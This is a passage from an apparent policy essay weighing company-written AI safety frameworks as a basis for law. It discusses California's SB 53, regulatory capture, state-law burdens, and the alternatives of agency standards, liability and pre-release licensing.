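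Another objection is that voluntary promises are already enforceable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, discusses a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies on internal controls and outside auditors. It notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might punish a company that publicly makes such a commitment and then breaks it. If so, a state law that enforces promises adds less than its supporters claim. But a company can avoid a deception claim by openly withdrawing a promise or never making one, and SB 53 makes both a little harder. The third premise still holds, but how much the public gains from it depends on how much the companies choose to promise.

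### Whether first steps lead to second ones

Singer and colleagues, who support the approach, write that California's early choices, such as how detailed frameworks must be, will shape how it manages these risks "for years to come". That is a reason to choose carefully, but it is also the objection to the fourth premise, because a weak first law may satisfy the demand for action and become the standard that everyone else copies. New York's governor used California's text to replace much of a stricter bill, and all three states ended up with the reporting threshold that did not cover the Hugging Face breach.

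AI companies may prefer laws built on their own frameworks. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation*, an essay in favour of self-regulation, cites the law professor Aram Gavoor, who writes that companies adopt voluntary governance partly to keep state and federal regulators away. He means this as advice to companies, but legislators can also infer from it that a company may support a mild law for the same reason.

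California, though, has begun to tighten its law, passing its two laws on auditors and verifiers less than a year after SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Later that month Newsom told state agencies to draft further proposals, including some ideas from the bill he vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

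The recommendations that followed in November would fix several of SB 53's weaknesses. They would shorten the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, widen the range of incidents companies must report, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but none of these proposals is law yet.

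The fourth premise is that rules will tighten and that disclosure will be the cause. The evidence that disclosure has this effect is thin. Newsom acted after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, which became public through Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside researchers. SB 53's incident reports are confidential, and the first anonymised summaries are not due until 2027. The published frameworks helped The Midas Project make its case against OpenAI, but the scandal over the breach did far more to change the politics. The Reason Foundation also worries that large developers will file their quarterly summaries of internal risk even when nothing has changed, burying the useful information in paperwork.

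Early rules seem more likely to stay unchanged if Congress passes them than if California does. ARI points out that the California Legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can easily return to a subject, whereas Congress can take years to update a law even when most people agree that it should. A federal copy of SB 53 that overrode state laws could therefore leave the whole country with an early version of the rules for years. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Anthropic privately shared a draft bill with lawmakers that would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. The bill would also have let companies pay their own evaluators, and critics doubted that any official could meet its conditions for blocking a dangerous model. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of it.

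### Capture and the antimonopoly objection

Antimonopoly critics also object that company-written standards let a few dominant firms define good behaviour for everyone else. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that large technology firms promote standards that match their own internal practices as "best practices", knowing that rivals with less money or different designs will struggle to comply. For example, the leading developers might agree that anyone training a powerful model needs a security operation costing $20 million a year. That would be 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20 percent for one that takes in $100 million.

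Regulatory capture occurs when rules come to serve the firms they cover because those firms shape them. *Law Proofing the Future* lists conditions that make an industry prone to capture: rapid innovation, concentrated resources, and regulators who know less than the firms. Frontier AI has all three. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, and 15 identified agenda-setting as a way the industry gains influence. By helping to decide which issues are debated, a company can influence policy without winning every debate.

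A September 2026 paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warns of capture and "regulatory moats" (summarised in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The paper notes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk, which may leave out harms to civil rights and liberties. This focus may be an example of capture. California's November recommendations also deal only with catastrophic risk. They argue that auditors who learn to test for catastrophic risks will find it easier to evaluate other harms later.

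*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) goes further and suggests that letting OpenAI, Anthropic and Google significantly influence AI policy is a form of capture. That definition is too wide, because any legislature would have to consult them, and their influence becomes capture only if the public gets worse rules as a result. The changes to SB 53 are better evidence of capture. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had weakened the bill, and the final text no longer required audits or specific detail.

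Moats and weak rules are different problems, though critics sometimes treat them as the same. A moat keeps rivals out because compliance is expensive, whereas the main complaint about SB 53 is that companies can comply so cheaply. A law could have both problems if it required a lot of paperwork and very little safety, but SB 53 in its present form is too light to keep out a serious competitor.

The law's thresholds also protect small firms. Brookings estimated that its heavier duties covered about five to eight companies. The federal FRONTIER Act uses a similar approach. Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would have to hire licensed verifiers for continuous assessment, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the commentary newsletter Amuse on X.

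The cost objection gets stronger once outside checks become compulsory. Amuse on X compares them to bridge inspections in a country where only three firms may inspect and every appointment takes nine months. A large developer could book its inspectors in advance, but a newcomer might run out of money while waiting. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have anticipated this problem, since the bill would have Congress's audit office examine the market for verifiers every year.

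Revenue thresholds don't address the democratic part of the objection, because voters still can't remove the people who write Anthropic's or OpenAI's safety thresholds. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, complains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026) that developers largely decide for themselves which safety thresholds justify a release. He thinks voluntary frameworks can't settle who should decide when an autonomous system is safe enough.

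Defenders reply that legislators had no public standard to use instead. That was mostly true in 2025, at least for detailed technical standards. But SB 1047 contained a general standard, a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and courts routinely apply such standards. The reply also gets weaker each year that governments could write something better and don't.

Ramzanali and Lenhart think the problem is wider than who writes safety rules. AI companies depend on cloud computing, personal data, search engines and app stores, where a few large firms already dominate. A law that covers only the riskiest models does not address that market power, however good its safety standards are.

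### Whether light state laws still burden innovation

Some critics think that even these laws go too far. Shortly before SB 53 passed, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that proposals in California and New York risked imposing costs on other states far greater than their local benefits. Their employer, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies. Their argument is partly legal, because the US Constitution stops states from placing excessive burdens on trade between states. In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer counted more than 1,000 pending AI bills and warned that a patchwork of state rules would help China. The Civitas Institute argues, for example, that if California mistakenly regulated models that could make self-driving cars safer, people in every other state would lose the benefit too.

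These are reasonable worries about state AI laws in general, but they don't apply very well to SB 53. Most of the 1,000 bills have nothing to do with frontier safety. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois cover the same ten subjects, so a company can write one framework for all three, as OpenAI did. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, including in other states' bills. The leading developers already did much of what SB 53 requires, so its extra cost to them is probably small.

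Investment also shows little sign of harm from SB 53. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that California attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, or about 90 percent of the US total. Half of that was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which the law covers. Investment might have been higher without SB 53, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that light regulation drives investors away.

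The critics' argument about the future is stronger. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that Illinois will require audits, New York's new office can add reporting duties, and Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. If more states pass differing laws, reconciling them will take money that companies could have spent on safety. A single federal law would solve that problem whether strict or lenient, so the cost of a patchwork is a reason for uniform rules but has little bearing on how strict they should be.

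### What the alternatives would need

Anyone who rejects company frameworks as a basis for law needs something to put in their place. There are three main candidates.

| | Standards written by an agency | Liability for harm | Licensing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it need? | A statute that lets the agency set limits, plus the staff and computing power to test models | Evidence that the developer caused the harm or danger, and enough assets to pay for it | Published criteria, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal |
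| Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | The agency, within limits set by the legislature | A judge or jury, one case at a time | The licensing body |
| When does it act? | Throughout a model's life | Usually after the harm | Before the public can use the model |
| How might it fail? | Companies capture the agency, or its standards fall behind | The damage exceeds what the company can pay | Officials delay or refuse for political reasons |

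California's November recommendations are the most developed American proposal for having a government agency set the standards. Their starting principle is that the state, "not companies themselves", should set the baseline, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed private verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models throughout development and give regulators their unredacted findings. The panel also suggests that officials might assign verifiers to companies, because an auditor who depends on a company for future work may go easy on it. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

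Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. They are sceptical of a popular compromise, proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, that would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its work. Without such laws and public supervision, an AI version would still be self-regulation.

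An agency can be captured as easily as a legislature. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI companies would try to capture a central regulator, and that universities, lawyers, healthcare firms and other groups whose income AI threatens would also have reasons to press it for protection. Legislators could limit that danger by confining the agency to catastrophic risk, but this would leave out the everyday harms that civil rights groups want it to address.

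**Liability.** States can already sue AI companies without a new agency or agreed tests, as California's suit against OpenAI shows. Huo reports that Attorney General Bonta summed up the principle as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". CNA also counts more than 30 private lawsuits against OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Settlements can be large. Ellen Goodman of Rutgers Law School points to one of $17 billion between Meta and state attorneys general, but she notes that courts took this on because the country had gone three decades without a legal framework for social media.

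Liability works less well for the rarest and worst risks. If a model helped someone cause an epidemic, the damage could exceed everything its developer owned, and the victims might never be able to trace the weapon to the model. Because a company can lose no more than it owns, it has too little reason to guard against greater damage. Courts would also have to decide what "proper safeguards" are. They often look at what careful firms in an industry do, and in frontier AI the best record of that is the companies' own frameworks. These frameworks could therefore influence the law even if legislators never mentioned them.

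**Licensing.** A licensing body could stop a dangerous model before it hurt anyone, which neither a lawsuit nor SB 53 reliably does. The United States came close to trying this in 2026, and it went badly. The June executive order told an intelligence-led group to arrange government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The arrangement was officially voluntary. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) lists what followed, including a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models and a two-week restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The government had published no criteria for either decision. Ball believes officials themselves didn't know what a company would have to do to satisfy them.

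De Mooy thinks reviewing models before release is reasonable in principle. She points out that export rules for encryption gave companies a clear public threshold, the key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. AI licensing would need a similarly clear threshold. Without one, officials could use their power for other purposes. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that a future administration could punish a company whose model it considered "too woke". It also reports that Emil Michael, a White House official, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

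California's panel proposes a narrower power, which would let state officials order a developer to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the developer could challenge the order in court, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed. Officials wouldn't need to approve every release, but the approach depends on someone noticing the danger in time.

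The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would license the verifiers instead of the models. For the largest developers, a licensed verifier would judge whether the company's framework, "followed as written", would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The verifier could therefore fail a company that had kept all its promises, which an Illinois auditor cannot do. The bill would still need a public definition of "acceptable", because otherwise private verifiers would replace the companies in deciding how much risk the public should bear.
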